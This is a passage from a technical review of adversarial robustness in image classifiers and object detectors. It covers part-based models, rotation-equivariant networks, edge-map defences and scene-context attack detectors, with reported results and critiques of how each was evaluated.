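Training adjusts both stages together. With $M$ for the hand-drawn part map, the loss is

$$L = (1-c)\, L_{\text{cls}}(x^*, y) + c\, L_{\text{seg}}(x^*, M), \qquad x^* = \arg\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_{\text{cls}}(z, y).$$

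The first term penalises a wrong class, the second penalises wrongly labelled pixels, and $c$ sets their relative weight. The attacked image $x^*$ comes from ten steps of PGD at 8/255, aimed only at changing the predicted class. The segmenter therefore has to label the parts correctly on $x^*$.

### More clean accuracy at equal robustness

The experiments used three datasets that already had part labels. PartImageNet has 24,095 photographs from 158 ImageNet classes. Sitawarin and colleagues used its 11 broad groups, such as "reptile", as the classes. They also cut 29,728 objects out of the street scenes in Cityscapes, for the models to classify as people or vehicles. PASCAL-Part supplied 3,662 images in five classes.

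They also trained models with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises any difference between the model's outputs on an image and on its attacked copy. The weight on this penalty sets the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, so they could match models on clean accuracy and compare their robustness. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

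| Training | Model | PartImageNet | Cityscapes | PASCAL-Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ResNet-50 | 74.7 / 37.7 | 79.5 / 68.4 | 47.1 / 37.8 |
| PGD | Downsampled | 85.6 / 39.4 | 94.8 / 70.2 | 49.6 / 38.5 |
| PGD | Bounding-box | 86.5 / 39.2 | 94.2 / 69.9 | 52.2 / 38.5 |
| TRADES | ResNet-50 | 90.6 / 7.7 | 96.7 / 52.5 | 80.2 / 12.6 |
| TRADES | Downsampled | 90.9 / 19.8 | 97.1 / 62.5 | 83.1 / 29.9 |
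| TRADES | Bounding-box | 90.8 / 24.1 | 97.1 / 63.0 | 88.5 / 29.5 |

The headline result, a gain of 15 percentage points in clean accuracy at about the same robustness, comes from the two-class Cityscapes task. Clean accuracy rose by 11 to 12 points on PartImageNet and 3 to 5 on PASCAL-Part. Robust accuracy rose by less than two points under PGD training. The larger robustness gains with TRADES training come from settings that favour clean accuracy so strongly that the PartImageNet baseline has little robustness. With a heavier penalty, ResNet-50 and the downsampled model both reached 83.4% clean accuracy on PartImageNet, with robust accuracy of 31.2% for ResNet-50 and 38.0% for the downsampled model.

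The evaluation is unusually careful. Two of the paper's authors, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, had earlier helped expose gradient masking in published defences. Robust accuracy falls below 2% when the budget grows to 32/255, as it should if the attack is working. The downsampled PartImageNet model was 71.0% accurate under RayS, a black-box attack that uses no gradients, and 39.4% accurate under AutoAttack, so there is no sign of gradient masking.

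Sitawarin and colleagues also attacked the part map. Adding the segmentation loss to PGD's objective weakened the attack. A two-stage attack, which first pushed the segmenter towards another class's part map and then attacked the class from there, sometimes beat ordinary PGD by a point or two but never beat AutoAttack. On Cityscapes, they used a reduced version of AutoAttack without the difference of logits ratio, which is designed to cope with badly scaled scores but needs more than two classes. Even so, accuracy on Cityscapes also fell to almost zero at the largest budget.

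### What the part labels contribute

Training the same architecture without part labels separates the effect of the labels from that of the architecture. The following results are for PartImageNet with PGD training.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| Downsampled, no segmentation labels | 76.9% | 39.6% |
| Downsampled, outlines of whole objects | 83.5% | 39.2% |
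| Downsampled, part labels | 85.6% | 39.4% |

The labels account for most of the gain in clean accuracy and none of the gain in robust accuracy. Part labels add 8.7 points to clean accuracy and whole-object outlines add 6.6, so Sitawarin and colleagues are right to conclude from the third row that part labels are better. But most of the benefit seems to come from teaching the network which pixels belong to the object and what kind of object it is.

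The arrangement of the parts matters even less. Averaging each part map down to a single number, which discards all information about position, gave the same accuracy as the 4×4 grid, 83.9% clean and 39.9% robust. The classifier does not need the part maps either. When given the segmenter's internal features instead, it reached 85.7% clean and 39.4% robust accuracy. These results suggest that learning to segment improves the network's features, whether or not the classifier bases its decision on the parts. They fit poorly with the idea that the model recognises a bird by finding a head attached to a body.

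Model size is unlikely to explain the gain, since the part-based model is only about 4% larger than its baseline. Part-based training also helped with a different backbone (the network at the core of the model). With EfficientNet-B4, it raised clean accuracy from 83.1% to 88.4% and robust accuracy from 37.1% to 41.4%.

Doubling the training set to 40,000 images, without any part labels, raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy by 4.2 points, compared with 1.7 points for adding part labels to the original set. A part-based model trained on the larger set reached 87.1% clean and 44.5% robust accuracy. It used hand-drawn part labels for only 2,000 of the images and labels from another segmentation network for the rest.

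### ROCK and its rules about linked parts

*Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is based on recognition-by-components, a psychological theory that people divide an object into its main parts and then identify it from those parts and their spatial relations. The paper's model, ROCK, replaces the learned classifier with rules about which parts should touch, such as a bird's head and torso.

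ROCK's segmentation network learns from part labels only. To test whether an image shows class $c$, ROCK looks at the parts of that class and keeps the largest connected region of each. Two parts are linked if their regions together form one connected area. Each rule $r$ that holds contributes a confidence $P_r^c$, which is the sum of the network's part probabilities over the two regions. The score of the class is

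$$S_c = \frac{\sum_{r} N_r \, \mathbb{1}[r \text{ holds}]\, P_r^c}{\sum_{r} N_r},$$

where $N_r$ counts how often the link occurs in the training images. Suppose the head–torso link of a bird appears 80 times in training and the torso–wing link 20 times, and that an image satisfies both with confidences of 50 and 30. The score is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 46. If an attacker opens a gap between head and torso, the score drops to 6.

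The drop is sudden because a link either holds or does not. This test has no useful derivative, so PGD cannot run on ROCK directly. Li and colleagues therefore designed five adaptive attacks. Four push the segmentation away from the correct labels, towards the part map of another image, towards pure background, or towards random labels at each pixel. The fifth, the importance attack, leaves out the link test and targets the rest of the score. In AutoAttack's gradient-based components, they replaced the usual gradient with the one from whichever of the five attacks had worked best.

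The table shows the accuracy under AutoAttack of classifiers trained without adversarial training. Face-Body is a simple two-class set of faces and headless bodies. The other two rows use ten classes from PASCAL-Part and 125 from PartImageNet. The last column gives the best accuracy among three convolutional networks that classify the object as a whole.

| Dataset | Budget | ROCK | Best whole-object network |
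|---|---|---|---|
| Face-Body | 2/255 | 43.3% | 18.7% |
| PASCAL-Part | 1/255 | 23.3% | 3.9% |
| PASCAL-Part | 2/255 | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| PartImageNet | 0.5/255 | 28.7% | 22.2% |
| PartImageNet | 1/255 | 9.2% | 4.8% |

ROCK is ahead in every row, but the perturbation budgets are tiny. At 2/255, half the usual ImageNet budget, its accuracy on PASCAL-Part is nearly as low as that of the others. Adversarial training made it possible to test larger budgets. After ordinary PGD training, ROCK scored 26.8% on PASCAL-Part under AutoAttack at 8/255, against 25.5% for a whole-object network with the same backbone. With the strongest of the four training recipes, the gap widened on both datasets, to 31.7% against 25.1% on PASCAL-Part and 17.3% against 9.7% on PartImageNet.

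These comparisons may overstate ROCK's robustness. Writing about part-based models in 2026, ROCK's first author and a new group of colleagues noted that its non-differentiable step could cause such an overestimate. They offered no new attack to test this, but the original results make the concern reasonable. On the PGD-trained PASCAL-Part model at 8/255, the four segmentation attacks left accuracy between 40.1% and 42.5%, while the importance attack cut it to 29.0%. The estimate thus depends heavily on how the attacker gets around the link test, and ignoring the test may not be the best way. Replacing it with a smooth approximation, as in BPDA, would give the attacker a gradient for separating parts.

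ROCK's ablations make this more important. Without adversarial training, a version that summed part probabilities instead of applying rules kept 19.4% accuracy on PASCAL-Part at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and 1.7% at 2/255, compared with 28.2% and 8.6% for the full model. Therefore, much of the apparent benefit comes from the stage that blocks the gradient, including nearly all of it at the larger budget. On PartImageNet, the rules added only two to three points.

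ROCK remained more accurate than the whole-object networks under three black-box attacks, which need no gradients and used about 5,000 queries per image. On PASCAL-Part at 2/255, ROCK's accuracy was 46.1% under RayS and 5.7% under AutoAttack, so attacking with the substitute gradients is more effective than searching without gradients. These results make complete gradient masking unlikely, but a better white-box attack could still close much of the gap.

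### Part labels for every ImageNet class

Both models needed datasets with part labels, and neither group could test on the full thousand classes of ImageNet. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which extends a 2024 conference paper, provides part labels for 100 training images in each of the thousand classes. The team reused PartImageNet's labels for 90 classes, and 50 annotators spent about 8,000 hours labelling the remaining 91,000 images, or a little over five minutes per image. At that rate, labelling all 1.3 million training images would take about 114,000 hours.

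Where Wikidata, a public database, listed an object's parts, the annotators used that list. For a hammer, it gives a handle, a striker and a hammerhead. For classes without a list, volunteers chose the parts that they thought mattered for recognising the object. A flatworm has no obvious parts, so the whole animal counts as one. ROCK has the same difficulty with a basketball. Li and colleagues then trained a segmentation network on the hand-labelled images and used it to label the rest of ImageNet. They discarded any predicted part that did not belong to the image's known class, such as a radio button on a cat.

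Their classifier, MPM, is a single-stage ResNet-50 with small extra branches that predict part maps from three of its internal layers, at resolutions of 7×7, 14×14 and 28×28. The training loss adds the errors of these part maps to the classification loss. Removing the branches after training leaves a plain ResNet-50 with no additional computation. This avoids the objection to ROCK, since an attacker faces a standard differentiable network. The design is also consistent with the earlier ablations, because the part labels shape the features but the classification does not depend on predicted parts.

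Li and colleagues adversarially trained MPM and a baseline at 4/255 with the same recipe, and tested both with AutoAttack on 10,000 validation images. They also trained several alternatives.

| Model, adversarially trained on ImageNet | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no part labels | 67.1% | 38.1% | 12.6% |
| MPM | 67.8% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
| Two-stage model in the style of Sitawarin and colleagues | 67.3% | 38.7% | 13.0% |
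| MPM, part labels on the last layer only | 67.3% | 36.9% | 8.8% |
| MPM, hand-drawn labels only | 65.5% | 33.0% | 9.4% |

Part labels added one point of robust accuracy. This result alone would be weak evidence, because the sampling error on a single accuracy figure near 39% is also about one point with 10,000 images. But the other results also favor MPM. It did better against L1 and L2 attacks, which neither model was trained on, and the average over all four attack settings rose from 19.3% to 20.8%. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet with a different backbone, MPM gained 0.9 points at both 4/255 and 8/255.

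Improving the training recipe helped at least as much as adding parts. At 4/255, the baseline in the first row is already 1.5 points more robust than the best earlier ResNet-50 in the comparison, which scored 36.6%.

Robustness also depends on the design. Training with the 100,000 hand-labelled images alone made the model much less robust than the baseline, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting on those images. Replacing part labels with whole-object outlines gave 37.3% at 4/255, again below ordinary adversarial training, although it improved results under L1 and L2 attacks. The two-stage model beat the baseline but has 60.9 million parameters, more than twice as many as MPM, because it outputs a map for each of 3,308 kinds of part.

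MPM scored higher than both earlier models on their own subsets of PartImageNet. It reached 43.7% at 8/255 on the 11 broad groups, compared with 39.4% for the downsampled model. But MPM was trained on all of ImageNet, and Li and colleagues warn that the figures are not directly comparable.

### Parts without adversarial training

When Sitawarin and colleagues trained on clean images only, their two part-based models reached 95.2% and 95.4% clean accuracy on PartImageNet, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, all three models scored 0.0%.

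The segmenter was as easy to fool as any other network. Without adversarial training, less than 10% of the labels in its part map were correct when PGD attacked the map directly, compared with more than 60% after adversarial training. Successful attacks on the adversarially trained model tended to change the labels of the parts but not their outlines. For example, the model might label a bird's head as a reptile's head.

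Part labels made the models rely more on shape, as expected from the argument based on human vision. On photographs restyled with the textures of other images, accuracy rose from 40.6% for ResNet-50 to 45.7% for the bounding-box model, again without adversarial training. But models of this kind scored zero under attack, so a modest shift from texture to shape is not enough to withstand an adversary, even though it helps with blur, noise and misleading backgrounds.

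The results for MPM are similar. Li and colleagues measured how often a model and human observers make mistakes on the same distorted images, beyond what chance would produce. Part labels alone raised this measure from 0.195 to 0.204, while adversarial training alone raised it to 0.252.

ROCK is the only one of these models claimed to be robust from parts alone, but that claim rests on tests with budgets of 2/255 or less and on a rule that obstructs the gradient. Better-tested results support adding part labels to adversarial training, where the labels mostly improve clean accuracy on small datasets. On ImageNet, where adversarial training already has 1.3 million images to learn from, they add about one point each to clean and robust accuracy.

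## Networks built on rotation symmetry or edge maps

A network can also use geometry without hand-drawn part labels. One way is to design its layers so that rotating an image changes their output in a predictable way. Another is to run an edge detector on the image and give the network both the resulting edge map and the original image.

### What equivariance guarantees

A function $f$ is equivariant to a transformation $T$ if

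$$f(Tx) = T' f(x),$$

where $T'$ is a known change to the output. If $T'$ changes nothing, $f$ is invariant to $T$. Ordinary convolutions are equivariant to shifts: when the image moves three pixels to the right, so does the feature map. They are not equivariant to rotations, because a filter for horizontal edges does not respond to vertical ones.

A group-equivariant convolution fixes this for quarter turns by applying every filter in four orientations. This gives four feature maps, $F_0$ to $F_3$. If $T$ turns the image by 90 degrees, then

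$$F_{k+1}(Tx) = T F_k(x),$$

with $F_4$ meaning $F_0$. The map that the upright filter produced on the original image reappears, turned by 90 degrees, as the output of the filter's turned copy. If every layer works this way and the last one averages over all orientations and positions, the class scores are the same whichever of the four ways up the image is.

A rotation-invariant classifier is guaranteed to treat an image and its rotated copies alike, but this guarantee doesn't cover $x$ and $x+\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small change to the pixels. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, point out that if a perturbation fools an invariant classifier on an image, the rotated perturbation has the same L∞ size and fools it on the rotated image. The classifier is therefore equally vulnerable on rotated and upright images.

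### Attacks that rotate and shift the image

Equivariance is more likely to help against attacks that rotate or shift an image than against attacks that change its pixel values. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let the attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its width and height. The attacker chooses only an angle and two shifts, so they tried every combination on a grid of 31 angles and 5×5 shifts. This lowered the accuracy of standard networks from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Gradient ascent on the same three numbers did much worse than the grid because it got stuck at the loss's many local peaks, which makes PGD a poor test of robustness to rotation.

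Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested three equivariant designs. G-CNNs use the quarter-turn construction above and add mirror images. H-Nets are equivariant to rotation by any angle, and ORNs have filters that rotate during the convolution. The attacks rotated images by up to 10 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels. Another attack, stAdv, distorts the image locally to make the network output a wrong label chosen by the attacker. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

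| Dataset and network | Rotation and shift | Rotation only | Shift only | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 6.2% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 92.6% |
| MNIST, G-CNN | 3.4% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 80.1% |
| MNIST, H-Net | 20.5% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 88.4% | 77.9% | 88.8% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10, G-CNN | 70.1% | 52.1% | 66.5% | 83.1% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 6.8% | 6.5% | 3.4% | not tested |
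| ImageNet, ORN | 5.7% | 5.4% | 4.3% | not tested |

Dumont and colleagues conclude that equivariant networks are significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks on all three datasets. The G-CNN results support this, although the guarantee for quarter turns does not cover a 10-degree rotation. The H-Net has the stronger guarantee but did worse than the ordinary network on rotations and shifts. On ImageNet, the gain was about one percentage point. These figures are averages over all transformations, whereas Engstrom and colleagues use a much harder test, which counts a network as fooled on an image if any transformation works.

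The large gain on CIFAR-10 may partly reflect a faulty baseline. Engstrom and colleagues found that random rotations and shifts, over a wider range of angles, reduced standard networks' accuracy by at most about 30 points, so an average attack success rate of 88% is surprisingly high. Dumont and colleagues also report that the ordinary network nearly always recognised transformed photographs of birds, and infer that it had learned stable features for that class. A network that labelled almost every transformed image "bird" would give the same result, and attacks on it would succeed about 90% of the time.

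Under pixel attacks, however, Dumont and colleagues saw no significant benefit from equivariance. FGSM and DeepFool fooled the networks completely in almost every case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) cites their geometric result but omits the exceptions.

### A claim about pixel perturbations

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* that equivariance protects against pixel perturbations too, without adversarial training. Their parallel design replaces the first layer of a small convolutional network with separate branches and joins their outputs. One branch is ordinary, another is equivariant to quarter turns, and some versions add a third that processes the image at several sizes. Their cascaded design applies the same kinds of layer one after another. In a third design, every convolutional layer is equivariant to quarter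 turns.

On CIFAR-100, PGD at a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255) left the ordinary network with 2.49% accuracy and the three-branch parallel network with 29.62%. At 0.04, the parallel network's accuracy was 6.04%. On CIFAR-10, the fully equivariant network with ten layers had 52.37% accuracy under PGD at 0.03, just under the usual 8/255, compared with 54.0% for an adversarially trained convolutional network. At 0.05, the figures were 37.80% and 42.1%.

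If this result holds up, changing the architecture achieves nearly as much as adversarial training. A claim this large needs a strong evaluation, but Wang and colleagues used only FGSM and PGD and do not state the number of PGD steps. They did not run AutoAttack, a gradient-free attack or a transfer attack. PGD was more effective than FGSM, and accuracy fell as the perturbation budget grew, so two of the usual signs of gradient masking are absent. But the same results can occur when PGD runs for few steps or the network's scores are badly scaled. The layers are differentiable, so AutoAttack would run on the network without modification and would be an easy first check.

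Their other results are less consistent. They also attacked CIFAR-10 images that already contained blur, noise or other corruptions. At a budget of 0.01, the three-branch network averaged 2.95% accuracy, below the ordinary network's 7.28%. The two-branch version averaged 13.59%, but fell to 0.81% at a budget of 0.03.

The theory does not fill the gap. It relies on CLEVER, a method that estimates how large a perturbation must be to change the label. CLEVER divides the gap between the scores of the predicted class $c$ and a rival $j$ by the steepest gradient of that gap near the image:

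$$\epsilon_{\min}(x) = \min_{j \neq c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{L_j}.$$

Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the steepness $L_j$ is the same for an image and its rotated copies, though it could be large for all of them. A second theorem compares small changes that follow the symmetry with changes that leave it. According to its proof, symmetry does not limit how the gradient varies in the second case. With quarter turns, an image has only four rotated copies, which are isolated points in the space of images. No small perturbation can follow the symmetry from one copy towards another, so every pixel attack belongs to the second case.

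### How symmetry can reduce robustness

A very simple example shows invariance making a classifier easier to fool. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, consider two grey images of $d$ pixels each, one with a single white dot and the other with a single black dot. Call grey 0, white 1 and black −1. A linear classifier that only has to separate these two images can look at the dot's own pixel, which gives a margin of 2 between the classes. If the classifier must also give the same answer wherever the dot appears, it has to weight every pixel equally, so all it can use is total brightness. With weights of $1/\sqrt{d}$, the two images score $1/\sqrt{d}$ and $-1/\sqrt{d}$, and the margin shrinks to

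$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

For a 28×28 image, this is 0.07. An attacker can fool the invariant classifier by imperceptibly darkening or brightening the whole image, but must erase the dot to fool the other classifier. In both cases, the gradient has length 1 and is the same for every shifted copy. The uniformity that Wang and colleagues prove for rotations is therefore present here, but it does not improve robustness.

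Singla and colleagues found the same tendency in real networks. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, fully connected networks, which have no built-in shift invariance, were more robust than shift-invariant convolutional ones, and making a convolutional network less invariant made it more robust. Their comparisons on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are weaker evidence because architectures such as ResNet and AlexNet differ in many ways besides invariance. In their synthetic tests, invariance reduced robustness only when it reduced the margin between classes.

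Kamath and colleagues prove a trade-off between robustness to rotation and robustness to pixel changes in an artificial dataset. Each example has one reliable feature, which matches the label $y = \pm 1$ with probability $p$, and $d$ faint ones, whose averages are $2c_t y/\sqrt{d}$ for a fixed pattern of signs $c_t$. Combining the faint features gives at least 97% accuracy, but an attacker can reverse all of them by moving each by $4/\sqrt{d}$, a tiny amount when $d$ is large. A rotation moves the faint features around in a cycle, as a quarter turn moves pixels, and leaves the reliable one in place. If a classifier is correct on a share $s$ of randomly rotated examples, its accuracy under attack is at most

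$$1 - \frac{1-p}{p}\, s .$$

With $p = 0.7$, a classifier that is 90% accurate on rotated examples can be at most 61% accurate under attack. A classifier that used only the reliable feature would be 70% accurate in both cases. The trade-off arises because the features that give high accuracy were constructed to be fragile, and those in real images may not be.

They then trained ordinary and group-equivariant networks on images with random rotations. As the range of training rotations widened, both kinds of network became more accurate on rotated test images and less robust to PGD. These experiments vary the training images, so they show that the trade-off also occurs in equivariant networks, but not that equivariance causes it. The following results are for VGG16, an ordinary convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The rotation column gives accuracy under random rotations of up to 180 degrees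 in either direction.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.89% | 0.05% | 33.99% |
| With rotated images | 85.00% | 0.00% | 83.78% |
| Adversarial | 80.08% | 44.88% | 33.07% |
| Adversarial, with rotated images | 54.60% | 32.79% | 53.69% |
| Rotated images first, then CuSP | 66.58% | 37.16% | 63.04% |

They propose CuSP, a training schedule that gradually increases both the rotation angles and the perturbation budget, which reduces the trade-off but does not remove it. Training for one kind of robustness and then the other does not work, because the network loses the first while learning the second. The two kinds conflict when one network must have both, but adversarial training alone barely changed accuracy on rotated images in this test. That result fits the view of Engstrom and colleagues that the two are largely independent.

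### Edge maps as an extra input

Edge-map defences rely on the observation that small perturbations leave an object's outline nearly intact. *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Borji, 2020) adds an edge map to the image as an extra channel and trains the network adversarially on both. The map comes from the Canny detector, a classical algorithm that marks each pixel as edge or not edge. At test time, the defence discards any edge map supplied with the image and computes a new one. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under 40-step PGD, with each network trained at the same perturbation budget used to attack it.

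| Network | Clean, trained at 8/255 | Attacked at 8/255 | Clean, trained at 32/255 | Attacked at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 80.7% | 45.0% | 31.6% | 5.6% |
| Image and edges, attacker's edge map kept | 83.4% | 15.5% | 77.6% | 0.6% |
| Image and edges, new edge map | 83.4% | 66.1% | 77.6% | 39.2% |

The last two rows show the same network under the same attack. PGD altered the edge map along with the other input channels, and the network relied heavily on the edge map. Recomputing it erased this part of the attack. The attacker had optimised an input that the defence never uses, so the 66.1% is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who knows how the defence works. On MNIST, with a fast form of adversarial training and a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 98.6% on clean images, 0.0% under 50-step PGD, and 98.6% again once the defence recomputed the edges. On CIFAR-10 at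 8/255, the complete defence raised robust accuracy from 38.1% to 41.6% with the same fast training, and from 44.9% to 45.2% with another fast training method.

The complete system computes $f(x, E(x))$, where $E$ is the edge detector. Changing a pixel affects the answer both directly and through the edges, so the attacker needs both terms of

$$\nabla_x L = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} + \Big(\frac{\partial E}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial E}.$$

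Canny's output is either 0 or 1, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and the second term vanishes. An adaptive attack would use BPDA, which replaces Canny's derivative with that of a smooth approximation. The attacker could then find which faint edges to create or erase.

Borji ran two experiments close to this test, but not the test itself. In the first, he trained a separate classifier on edges from HED, a differentiable neural edge detector, and FGSM and five-step PGD at 8/255 fooled it completely. In the second, he trained a network to imitate Canny on MNIST, and attacks on the imitation were also very effective. He then gave the attacked images from both experiments to a classifier that used real Canny edges, and it mostly remained accurate. These are transfer attacks, because the attacker never used the real detector during the search. The target was also a classifier that saw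 only edges, not the full defence. Borji expects the full defence to be even harder to attack, but he did not check this with either HED or the Canny imitation.

The failure of the two smooth versions suggests that outlines alone do not protect a classifier. Any protection must come from Canny's hard threshold, which may remove small perturbations or merely hide the gradient. Removal is plausible for white digits on a black background, where a faint change rarely creates an edge, but less so for photographs, which contain many weak edges close to the threshold. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained only on clean edge maps fell from 49.0% accuracy to 25.9% on edge maps recomputed from images attacked at 8/255, so the attack had changed the outlines enough to cause errors.

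### Shape bias and corrupted images

Borji's networks with edge maps were also more robust to blur, noise and other natural distortions, which he took as a sign that they relied more on shape. In *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested whether networks that rely more on shape are also more robust to such distortions. They trained ResNet18 on 20 ImageNet classes, using natural images alone or together with altered versions. To measure shape bias, they used 100 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and counted how often the network's label matched the shape. The last column is average accuracy over 15 kinds of corruption.

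| Images added to or used in training | Named the shape | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 11 of 100 | 64.69% |
| Images repainted in the style of paintings | 34 of 100 | 77.64% |
| Edge maps | 46 of 100 | 62.01% |
| Edge maps repainted in the same way | 55 of 100 | 71.81% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with natural images | 22 of 100 | 78.96% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of decisions based on shape and slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. The most robust network had only a modest shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles in the training images produces the robustness, and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. They did not test adversarial perturbations, but their result undermines Borji's inference, since a network can handle corruptions better without relying more on shape. It also suggests comparing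 edge-map defences with control networks trained on equally varied images but no edge maps.

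## Detectors that check whether objects fit the scene

The designs so far use the poses, parts and outlines of a single object, but an object's surroundings also give evidence of what it is. Suppose an attacker alters a stop sign at a junction so that a vision system labels it "toaster". The stop line, zebra crossing and street nameplate are still in the picture, and toasters rarely appear among them. A context check raises an alarm when it finds a mismatch of this kind.

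Most context checks monitor an object detector, a network that locates and labels each object in an image. An attacker can make this network mislabel an object (miscategorisation), miss one (hiding) or report one that isn't there (appearing).

A context check that flags an attacked image does not recover the correct label. If the check in a car rejects the label "toaster" for a stop sign, another part of the system still has to decide whether to brake. Robust accuracy is therefore the wrong measure for a context check, which succeeds if it flags the attacked image. Other defences try to get the label right despite the attack. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), for example, trains sign classifiers with help from a model that handles both images and text. With printed patches stuck to a real speed limit sign, these classifiers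 named the sign correctly in 12 of 16 photographs, compared with 6 of 16 for ordinary ones. The test was small, and it measured transfer because the patches had been computed on other models.

### Comparing each region with its surroundings

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, built a context check called SCEME for Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector with two stages. The first stage proposes regions that may contain an object, and the second labels each region. SCEME then works as follows:

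1. It builds a graph with one node for each proposed region and one for the whole scene, and connects all the nodes. Each region's node starts with the features $r$ that Faster R-CNN computed for that region.
2. Each region receives messages from the scene node and from the other regions. Two small recurrent networks use the messages to update $r$. Their gates, which are vectors of numbers, control how much of the old features to keep.
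3. The gate values therefore record how the region relates to its surroundings. SCEME joins them to the features to form a context profile, $p = [r, \gamma_{u1}, \gamma_{u2}, \gamma_{r1}, \gamma_{r2}]$.
4. For each class $c$, SCEME trains an autoencoder $A_c$, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder sees only profiles of clean regions that Faster R-CNN assigned to that class.
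5. At test time, the autoencoder of the predicted class $\hat{c}$ reconstructs the region's profile. SCEME flags the region if the reconstruction error $\ell(p, A_{\hat{c}}(p))$ exceeds a threshold.

If an attack changes the label "stop sign" to "speed limit", the speed-limit autoencoder has to reconstruct the profile of a region at a junction. It should do this poorly, much as a capsule network poorly reconstructs a 4 from its capsule for 3.

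Li and colleagues tested SCEME on PASCAL VOC, a photograph dataset with 20 object classes, and on MS COCO, which has 80 classes and more objects per image. They used digital perturbations and simulated stickers. The attacker knew the weights of Faster R-CNN but altered only one object or background region and did not try to evade SCEME.

They report results as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC-AUC). The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of clean regions flagged, across all alarm thresholds. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both shares. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked region has a larger error than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the table, the first figure is for SCEME and the second is for a version whose autoencoders receive only the region's own features,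 without the gate values.

| Attack | PASCAL VOC | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Miscategorisation, digital | 0.938 / 0.866 | 0.959 / 0.901 |
| Hiding, digital | 0.981 / 0.976 | 0.984 / 0.976 |
| Appearing, digital | 0.869 / 0.828 | 0.886 / 0.810 |
| Miscategorisation, stickers | 0.973 / 0.947 | 0.989 / 0.972 |
| Hiding, stickers | 0.976 / 0.964 | 0.968 / 0.954 |
| Appearing, stickers | 0.970 / 0.927 | 0.989 / 0.971 |

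SCEME scored above 0.95 in nine of the twelve tests. Feature squeezing, which compares the network's outputs on an image and a coarsened copy without using context, scored between 0.540 and 0.779.

The explicit context adds at most 0.076 to the AUC. The reduced version still uses some context, because features deep in a network respond to a large part of the image. But Li and colleagues also tested the toaster argument most directly, with a simple graph of which classes occur together. Against miscategorisation, the graph scored 0.675 and 0.810 on PASCAL VOC, and 0.605 and 0.546 on MS COCO. Much of SCEME's success may therefore come from detecting that a region's features are abnormal for its new label, wherever the object is.

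Context helps more when false alarms have to be rare. At a threshold that flags 0.1% of clean regions, SCEME detected 54% of 1,000 attacked stop signs, while the reduced version detected 33%. At a threshold that flags 10%, SCEME detected 93% and the reduced version 91%. Even a 0.1% false alarm rate may be too high, because Faster R-CNN proposes hundreds of regions per image. If an image had 300 regions with independent errors, about one clean image in four would trigger an alarm. Errors in overlapping regions are correlated, so the true share would be lower.

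### Describing the scene as a sentence

SCEME uses features from inside Faster R-CNN, so it needs retraining whenever that network changes, and it does not work with single-stage object detectors such as YOLO. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021), from largely the same team, presents a check that needs only the object detector's output. The system, SCENE-BERT, divides the image into a 3×3 grid and turns each object into a "word" that combines its class with its grid cell. It then orders the words by position to form a sentence. For MS COCO, the vocabulary has 720 words.

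SCENE-BERT is a language model trained to guess hidden words from the rest of the sentence. It learns from the datasets' hand-made labels and never sees an image. At test time, it hides each of the $n$ objects in turn and gives a confidence $q$ to the word $w_i$ that the object detector had reported. The lowest confidence becomes the score of the image:

$$s = \min_i \; q(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}, w_{i+1}, \dots, w_n).$$

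If the sentence contains a traffic light, a bus and a toaster, the model should give "toaster" a very low confidence score, which triggers the detector. The table gives the AUC for whole images, so the figures for SCEME differ from those above, which are for single regions.

| Dataset and object detector | Check | Miscategorisation | Hiding | Appearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, Faster R-CNN | SCENE-BERT | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
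| PASCAL VOC, Faster R-CNN | SCEME | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
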